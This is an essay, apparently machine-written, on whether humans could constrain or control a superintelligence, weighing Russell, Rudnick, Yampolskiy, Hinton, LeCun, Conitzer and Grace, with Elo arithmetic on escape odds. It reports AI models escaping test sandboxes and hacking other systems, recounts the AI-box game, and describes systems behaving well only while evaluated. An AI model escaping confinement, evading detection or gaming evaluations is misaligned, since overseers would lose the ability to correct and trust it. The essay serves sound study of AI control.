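# Can a Less Intelligent Agent Constrain a More Intelligent One?

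## The question and the terms it needs

Whether a less intelligent party can constrain a more intelligent one is an old question in politics and the economics of delegation, and it is now one of the main questions in thinking about artificial intelligence. Voters, shareholders and people who hire lawyers all try, with mixed success, to constrain someone who knows more or thinks faster than they do. For AI, the question is whether humans could constrain a superintelligence, a still hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

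In January 2023, Dagon, a user of the forum LessWrong, answered the question *how could humans dominate over a super intelligent ai* by pointing out that geniuses pay taxes and obey laws that merely competent people write and enforce. The tax office can collect from a brilliant physicist without anyone there outthinking her. Her employer deducts the tax before she sees her salary, and her bank reports the interest. If she hides the rest, a court can take her house. Legislators and clerks had set up most of this before she earned anything, and it works on her much as it works on everyone else.

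Would it still work if she were far cleverer than that? *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of superintelligence and legal personality, observes that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. Dagon was doubtful, writing that nobody knows whether people could overcome bigger differences in reasoning power, and that there is no reason to believe the threats that work even on very smart sociopaths would have any effect on an AI. The first doubt is about the size of the gap in intelligence, and the second is about the kind of agent being constrained. The physicist has a salary and a body, and she does not want to go to prison. A machine with no salary, body or fear of prison would be hard to tax even if it were only as intelligent as a human.

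By late 2026 the question has become practical. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain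 in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people. They added that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its sandbox, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the OpenAI proposal does not specify what the first limit should be, who would check that developers keep to it, or what would happen to a developer that did not comply.

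### Intelligence, power and the gap

A popular definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. When Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer and essayist, offered this definition in conversation, he was asked whether it made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel (2026) conceded the point in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, since the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

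If intelligence is defined as getting what you want, the definition settles the question before anyone has looked at a case. Whoever prevails counts as the more intelligent party, so a less intelligent party can never prevail over a more intelligent one. A definition of superintelligence that made it uncontrollable by definition would have the same defect.

So we need to distinguish intelligence from power. Intelligence is skill at finding actions that achieve a goal, across many kinds of task. Power is what a party can bring about with its intelligence, resources, position, knowledge and allies. Stalin had enormous power, but to judge how intelligent he was, we would have to see how much someone else could achieve with the same police force.

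Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, builds a comparison of that kind into a formal definition. Give two systems the same accessible knowledge, the same computing budget and tasks from the same domain. Each puts forward a ranked list of *k* hypotheses, and an agreed test accepts or rejects each one. A system's score on a task is

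score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where aᵢ is 1 if hypothesis *i* passes and 0 if it fails, and the weights wᵢ never rise as one goes down the list, so that a good guess near the top counts for at least as much as one near the bottom. The more intelligent system in that domain is the one with the higher expected score over many tasks. This deals with Stalin nicely, since extra knowledge and extra resources drop out of the comparison. It is also narrow. Luuk calls the quantity "epistemic intelligence", and it covers picking hypotheses that turn out true; talking a guard into opening a door is a different skill, and possibly the one that matters. Luuk cites broader definitions too, among them Legg and Hutter's, which is achieving goals across many environments. That sounds like the definition that got Patel into trouble, but it is safe as long as both agents start from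 the same position in each environment.

The capability gap is how far the stronger party exceeds the weaker at the tasks that decide the contest between them. In the tax case, those tasks are hiding income and finding it. A gifted topologist may well be worse at hiding income than an average inspector is at finding it. If so, a topologist who pays tax is not an example of a weaker party constraining a stronger one. A gifted tax lawyer would be a better test, and gifted tax lawyers do save their clients a good deal of tax.

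"Superintelligence" can refer to intelligence gaps of very different sizes. The *Superintelligence FAQ* uses the word for a mind much more intelligent than any human. *The Power of Intelligence* uses it for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, limited only by the laws of physics, though it acknowledges that weaker notions exist. Anything impossible for a system limited only by physics is also impossible for every less capable system, but a constraint that holds a slightly superhuman system may not hold a vastly superhuman one.

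No one has a good way to measure the gap in intelligence, either. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on 22 November 2026 that people could lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. It is hard to say how a system a thousand times smarter would differ from one a hundred times smarter. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as its "closest approximation of model IQ", and uses it alongside other evaluations. Researchers would have to establish separately how a given improvement in perplexity translates into skill at deceiving an overseer or breaking into a server.

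### Harming, constraining, controlling and trapping

A less intelligent thing can harm a more intelligent one without controlling it, and there are many examples. A virus can kill the scientist who studies it, but it doesn't determine which experiments she runs or which papers she publishes while she is alive.

To constrain a party is to remove or penalise some of its options, whatever that party wants. For example, a caretaker who locks the laboratory at ten constrains a physicist who would like to work until two. The door stays locked even if she thinks he is stupid. But he cannot stop her from going home to work on theory or finding a job at a laboratory with longer hours.

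Control is more demanding: it is the ability to direct or stop another party reliably. A factory owner who knows no engineering can order the chief engineer to shut the plant, and the plant shuts, including on days when she thinks the order is stupid. Those days are the test. If she complies only when she already agrees, the owner has no control over her, however smoothly the factory runs. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds a condition for any override of an artificial governing agent: using it must not require abilities greater than those of the people who hold it. An off switch that the owner could use safely only if he understood the plant better than his engineer would be worth very little to him. (Luuk uses "control" differently, for the set of actions that an agent can itself carry out with its permissions, tools and access. In the vocabulary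 above, that is one ingredient of power.)

To trap, or ensnare, a party is to set up a constraint in advance that holds without anyone having to outthink that party at the time. For example, a brilliant robber who arrives at a shop at midnight might talk the night clerk into almost anything, but the clerk can't open the safe if it has a time lock set for nine in the morning. A trap can also work by making an action too expensive. A contractor who has put down a large enough deposit can still walk off the job, but has no reason to because he would lose more money than he gained.

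When the gap in intelligence is large, the more intelligent agent may find ways around its constraints that their designers missed. In Slashdot's *Can We Stop AI Outsmarting Humanity?*, which reposts part of a 2019 Guardian article, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn asks the reader to imagine "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind five-year-olds". The comparison assumes that a prison's strength comes from its builders' intelligence, but some of it comes from materials such as concrete.

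One of these relations can hold without the others. The tax office constrains the physicist but cannot tell her what to research, and a hunter can trap a bear in a pit without being able to make it do anything useful. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that there are very few precedents for a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Because his claim is about control, examples of viruses that kill people or tax offices that constrain physicists do not answer it. People who only want to keep an AI system away from a particular laboratory need to constrain it, but they do not need full control of it.

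### How large a gap, and for how long

Chess is one of the few contests in which the gap has a unit. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. For the weaker player,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09 points a game. Over a hundred games, that is about nine wins, eighteen draws, or a mix of the two. Each further 400 rating points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten.

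How bad this is for the weaker player depends heavily on what she needs to do. The table shows a ten-game match, assuming for simplicity that there are no draws and that the games are independent.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score per game | Chance of winning at least one game in ten | Chance of winning all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 98.8% | 1 in 27,000 |
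| 200 | 0.24 | 93.6% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 400 | 0.09 | 61% | 1 in 26 billion |
| 800 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 1 in 110 billion billion |

Over enough games, a player rated 400 points below an opponent will probably win at least once, but a player who has to win every game is likely to fail even against an equal. Indefinite control is more like having to win every game, since one escape may be enough to end it, so it cannot depend on beating the other party at every attempt. The tax office, for example, collects through payrolls and banks instead of trying to outwit the physicist on equal terms.

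Chess can understate the weaker side's chances in some respects and overstate them in others. Both players start with the same pieces, whereas a prisoner and a warder seldom have equal resources. Weaker players also do somewhat better in real games than Elo's model predicts. If the first failed escape gets a system shut down for good, the system has only one attempt, but if a successful escape cannot be reversed, the people holding the system cannot try again either.

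The formula also treats a large gap as a bigger version of a small one, but Rost argues that at some point it becomes a different problem. Legislatures already delegate to central banks, courts and regulators that know far more than they do. This works because the legislature can still monitor the institution, judge its record and withdraw its powers. Rost calls this bounded asymmetry, and applies six tests to an imagined superintelligence with a limited role in government. The tests include accountability, corrigibility (whether people can correct the agent or shut it down) and resilience under stress. The superintelligence fails four of the six for structural reasons, and the failures begin to occur together because each test relies on the same human capacity for oversight. Three independent checks that each miss one bad act in ten will all miss the same act only once in a thousand times,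 but the rate returns to one in ten if all three depend on one reader who does not understand what he is reading. Rost's argument is conceptual and concerns machines that govern people, and Rost does not locate the point at which a bounded gap becomes a radical one. The worry about shared dependence applies just as well to people trying to contain a machine.

Much of the disagreement about controlling AI comes from people having different gaps in intelligence and different lengths of time in mind. Someone who thinks that humans, with more money and greater numbers, could constrain a slightly superhuman system for a year need not disagree with someone who thinks that nobody could constrain a vastly superhuman one forever. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, found one pessimistic line of argument in six chains of reasoning from four speakers. It starts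 with AI surpassing human-level intelligence. The next step is that "a vastly more intelligent entity" can model, predict and exploit lesser beings, and the conclusion is that humans cannot control it. Between the first two steps, the argument moves from a gap that might be slight to one that is vast.

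## The argument that the more intelligent party wins

The best-known argument that people could not control a superintelligence starts with gorillas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, observes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally produced the line that led to humans. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, he writes that the gorillas' species "has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

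Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI systems will become more intelligent than humans.
3. The more intelligent party finds options that the less intelligent party cannot foresee.
4. One unforeseen option is enough for the more intelligent party to get free.
5. Therefore humans will not keep control of AI systems.

The conclusion follows even without the first premise. But that is the only premise supported by a long historical record, and I suspect most people who find the argument convincing are thinking about the gorillas.

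### Why humans dominate gorillas

A person alone in a forest without tools does not dominate a gorilla. Transpolitica attributes human control of gorillas, elephants and tigers to three things: technology (spears, tranquiliser guns, special enclosures), strength of numbers, and raw cunning. Only cunning involves one human outthinking one animal. A zookeeper who sedates a gorilla uses a drug and a gun that other people invented and that she probably couldn't have invented herself, and she can call for help if the dart misses.

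Human dominance rests on accumulated culture and cooperation as well as on individual intelligence. People had brains much like ours for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone kept animals in zoos. The main changes in that time were in how much people knew and how many of them worked together.

A defender of the argument can answer that culture and cooperation depend on intelligence too. Gorillas also live in groups and have had as long as humans to invent a tranquiliser gun, but they haven't. I think some level of individual intelligence was necessary, but humans also needed a great deal of accumulated knowledge and cooperation to turn it into dominance.

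The reply from culture is less reassuring about AI than one might hope. A single system somewhat cleverer than a person would be in the position of a clever person facing all of humanity, which is much weaker than a zookeeper's. But developers train AI systems on human writing, so the systems start with a large share of our culture. They may also cooperate better than we do. Geoffrey Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that thousands of digital agents could share what they learn, so that when one learns something "all the others know it instantly". The reply therefore answers worries about a single brilliant machine well, but is a poor answer to worries about a large population of them.

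The comparison with gorillas fails in another way that favours humans. Developers can test an AI system, alter it or decide not to produce it, at least until it is good enough at resisting them, whereas gorillas never had these options with early humans.

### The move nobody foresaw

In November 2026, Hinton said on the American television show *Firing Line* that he used to expect superintelligence in 10 or 20 years. He added that worried people inside the large technology companies now think it could come within the next few, according to a Chinese transcript in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute is doubtful and expects physical limits on computing infrastructure to slow progress before then, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit.

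How far AI surpasses us matters more for control than when it does. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will not get much smarter than us. It might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. Such a system would be smarter than anybody alive, but people could still follow its reasoning with enough time and help. Conitzer doubts that AI would stop there, because humans appeared so recently that it would be surprising if we were already close to the limit. I share this doubt, but nobody knows whether it will.

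There is good evidence that capable agents find options their opponents miss, and some of it doesn't involve superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ran an experiment in which he played an AI locked in a box and another person played the gatekeeper. They communicated only by text, and the gatekeeper earned $10 for keeping him in. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) recounts that Yudkowsky talked his way out in both of the first two games. He has never explained how. His 2008 essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* reports that he later played three more games for higher stakes and lost two. Five games is a small sample, but most people would presumably have expected the gatekeeper to win all of them.

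AI systems have now escaped confinement outside of role-play. Egan reported in *Godfather of AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems, and that Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Hinton said he did not expect people to keep control "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape".

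I think he is right about outthinking them. But a weaker party does not have to foresee every escape if it can take away something that every escape requires. Rudnick denies that this is possible against a superintelligence, and compares controlling one to playing a fair game of chess against AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman game-playing program. You might win if you could take days over each move while AlphaZero had minutes, or if a more powerful computer helped you, but he counts those as cheating. But he also says that the only rules in the real world are the laws of physics, and by that standard neither is cheating. People can give themselves more time, more computers and a better starting position without breaking the laws of physics, and AlphaZero cannot win a game in which it starts with only a king.

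The remaining claim is that one unforeseen option is enough for the more intelligent party to win. Hinton makes a version of this argument about cyberattacks, where the defender has to stop every attempt because the attacker needs only one success. He also told the Guardian that if AI takes over "you don't get a second chance", as Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reported. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, describes a school of thought that holds this view. Its members believe that once anyone activates a superintelligence without having solved alignment (getting it to want what its makers want), people can never regain control of it or change its goals.

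Guards have to stop every escape attempt. If they have a 99% chance of stopping each one, they have only a 37% chance of stopping 100 independent attempts in a row.

However, the same arithmetic can work against the escaping party, because it disadvantages whichever side needs a long run of successes. Getting out of a sandbox is usually the first of many steps. The system may then have to copy itself somewhere and pay for computing power, all without being noticed. If there are ten such steps and each carries a one-in-five chance of detection, the system gets through all of them unnoticed about 11% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a superintelligence would presumably be much harder to detect.

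No escape so far has been final. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each went on to report theirs. The premise is true of an escape that gives a system enough power to prevent anyone from undoing it, but people who use the argument need to explain how a system would get from an escape like the reported ones to one that gives it that much power.

Humans could also lose control without any AI system escaping. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes AI systems becoming much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them. The systems also use their better judgement to manipulate situations and take decisions that nobody gave them. Once they make most of the decisions, humans no longer control the future. AI Impacts lists one main counterargument, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far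 better than they are at its job. This is true of software so far. But a route planner only finds the way, and its owner still chooses where to go. The argument is about systems that would make that sort of choice as well.

### Uncontrollable by definition

Rudnick thinks that all this evidence is unnecessary, because a superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition. In outline, his argument is that a superintelligence is more intelligent than every human, and that anyone who can limit what it does is at least as intelligent as it is. If humans solved the control problem, at least one human could limit what a superintelligence does. That human would then be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction. Rudnick concludes that control is logically impossible, however clever our engineers are.

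Rudnick's argument is valid, but his definition of superintelligence does not support the premise that only an equal can limit one. He takes the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and like the usual one, it describes how well the machine thinks. A machine could meet it without having an internet connection.

Rudnick knows that the claim is false of intelligent creatures in general, and gives the counterexample of *Ophiocordyceps*, a fungus that infects ants and steers them to their deaths. He therefore restricts the claim to superintelligences, and has to explain why they should be different from ants. He admits that the answer is unknown, but suggests that limits might stop working above some threshold of intelligence, much as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power. He supports this with Yudkowsky's box and AlphaZero. These are reasons of a sort, but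 they are empirical reasons that could be investigated, and the argument no longer depends on the definition.

One imaginable exception is enough to refute a claim about every possible world. For example, a superintelligence might run on a computer with no network connection and a battery that lasts an hour. After an hour the machine stops. The person who chose the battery has limited what a superintelligence can do, and did not need to be highly intelligent to do so. Rudnick requires a "significant" limit, meaning one that would not exist without human intervention and that lasts as long as the system does. The battery meets both conditions. Perhaps a real superintelligence would find a way to recharge itself, but Rudnick would have to examine the computer and the room it stands in to show that.

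Rudnick introduces the word "significant" to deal with two objections he takes seriously. One is that developers could give a system a goal while it is only as intelligent as a human, and it would choose to keep that goal as it improved. Similarly, Gandhi, who did not want to kill anyone, would not have pressed a button that made him want to. The other objection is that a superintelligence might consent to limits. Rudnick replies that such limits last only as long as the system wants them to. A brain injury could change Gandhi's mind, and a cosmic ray could flip a bit in the machine's memory. He is right that neither limit is guaranteed to last, but a limit can work without a guarantee, as prisons do even though an earthquake could open them.

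One could go further than Rudnick and include uncontrollability in the definition of superintelligence. Fewer machines would then meet the definition. A system that proved every open conjecture in mathematics would not count as superintelligent if people had managed to confine it, but they would still want to know whether the confinement would hold.

### Yampolskiy's case for impossibility

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is probably the best-known defender of the view that control is impossible. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) collects arguments and evidence from many fields and concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He argues that they can at best make AI "safer", which he thinks is not enough when human survival is at stake.

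Yampolskiy begins with the burden of proof. Hundreds of papers a year assume that the control problem has a solution, he writes, and none of them has proved it or even argued for it rigorously. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before investing in a solution. This is a reasonable complaint about the field, but the lack of a proof that a problem is solvable doesn't show that it is unsolvable. Yampolskiy himself borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible", one meaning a mathematical proof from stated axioms and the other meaning "I can't see any way to do that." He is aiming for a proof, but an argument from the burden of proof can only support "impossible" in the second sense.

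Yampolskiy also collects more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related terms, and they describe different problems. Some require that systems with any degree of intelligence stay strictly under human control, while others require only that the AI does not want to do bad things. A superintelligence that nobody could command but that wished people well would meet only the milder definitions. Yampolskiy combines them into the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. That goal is about as demanding as any in the collection, so a proof that it is impossible would not rule out the milder ones.

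Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard. He considers the worst case, an AI that keeps improving itself to superintelligence and beyond, because a solution to this would also cover easier cases. That is sensible when looking for a solution, but it doesn't help show that there isn't one, because easier cases can be manageable even if the hardest is hopeless. He accepts this for a program that plays noughts and crosses, which people can verify completely. He leaves the cases in between, which include most of what anyone will build in the next few years, for future work.

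Nor is it obvious why, as he puts it, there is "no such thing as partial safety" where extinction is concerned. A measure that cut the risk from 20% to 2% would not make anyone safe in Yampolskiy's sense, but I would want it adopted. (Transpolitica mentions another obstacle, the halting problem, which rules out a general method for predicting what programs will do.)

Yampolskiy establishes that nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence and that many people write as though somebody had. He is less clear about whether the problem can be solved. He says it is unsolvable, but a paragraph later he writes that we do not currently know its status with any degree of confidence. He may mean that its status was unknown before his paper.

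### Looking for precedents

Examples may help if logic doesn't settle the matter. Shortly after leaving Google in 2023, Hinton asked Lazarus to think of cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. Lazarus had no answer. Hinton offered Covid, then rejected it because the virus makes no decisions about what should happen and so is "not in charge". The only real example he knew was a baby controlling its mother.

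He repeated this in December 2024, and two Guardian readers wrote letters accusing him of overlooking some large examples (Withers and Burt, 2025, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*). Rachel Withers argues that fairly dumb things regulate human behaviour all the time, and gives coronaviruses as an example. A coronavirus harms people, and it also constrains them by making a crowded party a worse option. But it cannot direct them. Governments ordered the lockdowns, and their orders differed even though the virus was the same.

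Predators can also constrain much more intelligent creatures. A tiger near a village can kill people and keep the rest indoors after dark. But it can't control what the villagers do indoors, and they can use that time to plan how to get rid of it.

Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer and a sceptic about superintelligence, gives two humorous examples against the idea that intelligence automatically gives you power over less intelligent creatures. Stephen Hawking could not have put an unwilling cat into a carrier. And in 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill emus that were eating farmers' crops, but the emus more or less won by scattering. Both examples are weak precedents for control. The cat could resist being moved, but it could not stop Hawking from leaving without it. The emus avoided being shot, but they did not control the army. Their success might give some comfort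 to humans who wanted to stay out of a superintelligence's way, but not to those who wanted to control one.

Burt's examples are slavery and political oppression, and I think they are better than Hinton's. Burt says that any difference in intelligence between oppressors and oppressed is irrelevant to how well these institutions work. A great many slaves must have been cleverer than their owners, yet the owners directed their work by force, for life. This was control against the slaves' will, though it was imperfect, since people escaped and rebelled, and each owner relied on laws, weapons and other owners to maintain it. The gap in intelligence was also never larger than the gap between two humans, but within that range, Hinton's claim to know only one example is wrong.

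The zombie-ant fungus is another exception. An infected ant climbs, bites into a leaf high up and dies there, and the fungus grows out of its body and infects more ants. The fungus does much more than harm the ant, because it makes the ant do something specific that the fungus needs. According to research that Rudnick cites, the fungus invades the ant's muscles but not its brain, so it apparently moves the ant without changing what the ant wants. If an ant is more intelligent than a fungus, as seems hard to deny, then a less intelligent organism is controlling a more intelligent one.

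Rudnick thinks the fungus's example doesn't help us, because the nearest human equivalent is a box, and boxes leak. I'm not sure that this is the nearest equivalent. The fungus works from inside the ant, and developers also have access to the inside of an AI system: they can read and change the numbers that determine its behaviour. But they mostly don't know which numbers to change. Hinton made this point on *Firing Line*, saying that people write the program by which a neural network learns but don't really know what it has learned from the data. The fungus has no such knowledge either, but its method evolved through attempts on an enormous number of ants, and it didn't matter how many of the early attempts failed.

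### The mother and the baby

In 2023 Hinton mentioned the mother and baby mainly to show that precedents offered little comfort. The mother "is wired so that she can't stand the baby crying", he told Lazarus, and the gap in intelligence between her and the baby is smaller than the one he expects between AI and us. By August 2025 he had based his plan for AI on this exception. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas he called a baby controlling its mother "the only model we have" and urged technology companies to build maternal instincts into AI. He admitted to Zhao (2025) that December that he had held this view for only a few months.

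He has repeated the proposal through 2026. In Toronto, according to BetaKit, he said that AI systems should care more about us than about themselves, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". In *Hinton吹哨了：AI已经有意识*, a Chinese report on a June interview, 听雨 (2026) describes his attention as moving from how to restrain AI to why a superintelligence would want to treat people well. He made the proposal again in his Gödel Lecture in Vienna, and in October at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. There, Magdaleno reported for the news agency EFE, he explained that a baby's cry can determine what its mother does because instinct drives her to respond.

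This explanation is correct, and it shows why the baby isn't controlling the mother. The mother learns from the cry what the baby wants, and her own motives lead her to provide it. The same cry would get the baby nothing from a wolf, or from an adult who doesn't care about babies.

A baby can get his mother to pick up a dropped spoon again and again, as Hinton says, but when they disagree about anything important, she decides. She doesn't let him play with a bread knife, and she has him vaccinated however much he screams. He can constrain her by making her night miserable, but he has nothing like the power of the factory owner, who could have his plant shut even when his engineer disagreed.

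Hinton more or less accepts this argument. He says we need AI mothers, not AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes this line and attacks the metaphor as sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine. Being able to fire someone is a large part of controlling them. If people cannot fire a superintelligence, they need to be right about its motives, because they won't be able to correct them later.

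Evolution installed the maternal instinct long before the baby was born, so the baby did not have to. Developers would have to install it in AI themselves, and Hinton thinks they might manage it "because we're still in control", as he said at Ai4 in August 2026. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies how a neural network might learn care, on the principle that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. But IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for ensuring that a superintelligence would consistently put human safety first. Developers might also be unable to tell whether they had succeeded, because a system that notices an evaluation may behave well until it is over. In Tenerife Hinton called this a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

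Even if the instinct takes, it might not last in a system that could rewrite itself. Hinton argues that the system would not want to remove it. A mother woken by crying may wish she could sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is the Gandhi argument again, and I find it fairly persuasive for deliberate changes, but it does not cover accidental ones. Hinton also said in Las Vegas in 2025 that "most" of these AI mothers would want to keep the instinct, which should worry anyone who believes that a single escape is enough. In Toronto he answered that only the caring AIs could protect us from the rogue ones, which would leave humans as bystanders in a contest between superintelligences.

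Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of one he had been making for years. In LeCun's "objective-driven AI", developers hard-wire a system so that it can only take actions that serve the goals they have given it, subject to guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists two broad guardrails he suggested, subservience to humans and empathy, along with simple rules such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife". He sees the guardrails as the machine's equivalent of animals' evolved instincts.

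Hinton and LeCun are further apart than LeCun's remark suggests. Hinton thinks that keeping machines permanently subservient won't work, and subservience is one of LeCun's guardrails. Subservience would also give people a kind of control that babies lack, since a subservient system obeys even when it disagrees. But the guardrails might not hold against a superintelligence. A rule about kitchen knives covers a danger that LeCun can foresee, while the worry is about dangers he can't. Hard-wiring also helps only if the system can't change the wiring. Yudkowsky, quoted by Rudnick, expects a self-modifying AI to treat a line of its original code as information about what its programmers wanted, and the code would not force it to agree with them.

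LeCun adds that parental instincts extend to other species, so humans and many other animals also look after helpless or cute creatures, including some they might otherwise eat. This is true, but we still eat most of those animals. In Tenerife, Hinton gave the example of chickens, which we consider less intelligent than ourselves and therefore not entitled to rights.

### Humans who work for ants

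Conitzer argues that even if developers solved all of this, and a superintelligence really did try to do what people wanted, people might still be disappointed. He imagines that ants have aligned humans with their interests, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of humans who serve them. He asks whether any version of this alignment would count as a success by the ants' own concepts, leaving aside how they could have achieved it.

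In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, as instructed. They never develop science, because no ant could have asked for it. When a disease arrives, the humans do not know how to respond, and the colonies collapse. The ants might instead reward results and leave the methods to the humans. In the second memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They release the anteaters next to the colonies and kill them, sometimes after an anteater has eaten many ants. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody can explain farms to them.

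Several of the memoirs describe more cautious arrangements. Under one, the humans may study the world but not change how they act, so they identify a fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it. Under another, the humans may only give information, so they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. Under a third, the humans may take only actions that an ant would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal drug. In each case the ants keep much of the control but die of something the humans could have cured.

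The last two memoirs give the humans much more freedom. In one, they may change anything except the ant hill, which is sacred, so they fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting ant hills on Earth. Some ants might have liked to see another planet, in a slightly different hill, but that is forbidden. Rudnick, following Bostrom and Yudkowsky, similarly argues that if the ancient Greeks had fixed the values of a superintelligence, it might still be defending slavery. In the final memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council means well, but it ends up accelerating some of the ants to nearly the speed of light, and the ants no longer have any say in what happens to them.

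I think Conitzer has found a real trade-off. If the weaker party insists on understanding and approving everything, it gets only the help it could have imagined. If it lets the stronger party go beyond that, the outcome depends on the stronger party's judgement, and the weaker party is back in the position of the baby.

How bad this is depends on whether we would really be like the ants. Unlike ants, people can ask questions, learn and check at least some answers. Conitzer replies that he sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important, and mentions that we still have little intuition for quantum physics after a century. He also allows that researchers may have more modest systems in mind, such as an AI vastly better than us at engineering but ordinary at other things, and that their methods may work well for those.

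It also depends on what people want control for. Someone who wants a superintelligence to give humanity the best possible future should be troubled by the ants that died for lack of an antifungal drug. But those ants were no worse off than ants with no humans to help them, and the humans in that memoir never built an anteater farm. Conitzer says that we might settle for such an outcome, provided we admit what we would be giving up.

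## How intelligence turns into power

The humans in Conitzer's stories can already build bridges, farms and laboratories when the ants start giving them orders. A superintelligence on a new computer, however, would start with only what its developers had connected it to. It might quickly design a better battery, but it would still need someone to buy the lithium to build it. If intelligence achieves little without money, access, information and other people's cooperation, a less intelligent party can constrain a more intelligent one by withholding them.

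### What intelligence has to borrow

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from the other side of the world. Bob's advantage comes from accumulated culture, which also lets humans dominate gorillas. Grace argues that a person's share of a society's accumulated power depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or let them vote, and that people could refuse all of these to an AI system.

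Grace expects a somewhat superhuman system in that position to gain power slowly, if at all. Its owners would sell its work and keep the money. A system twice as clever as any human would not have technology twice as good as ours, because each individual contributes almost nothing to the technology they use. Even with John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years.

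AI systems can probably draw on human culture too, as she accepts, so her argument depends mostly on people withholding rights, money and positions from them. People have not withheld much since she wrote it. Luuk notes that companies now deploy agents that call tools, browse the web and run code on their own.

Grace says she knows of no reason to think that intelligence will still win in the long run from a poor starting position. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far short of world domination. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. One could object that all humans are nearly equal in intelligence, so comparing them tells us little about a much larger gap. Grace replies that human ability varies a lot. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate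 the best players from the worst, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random.

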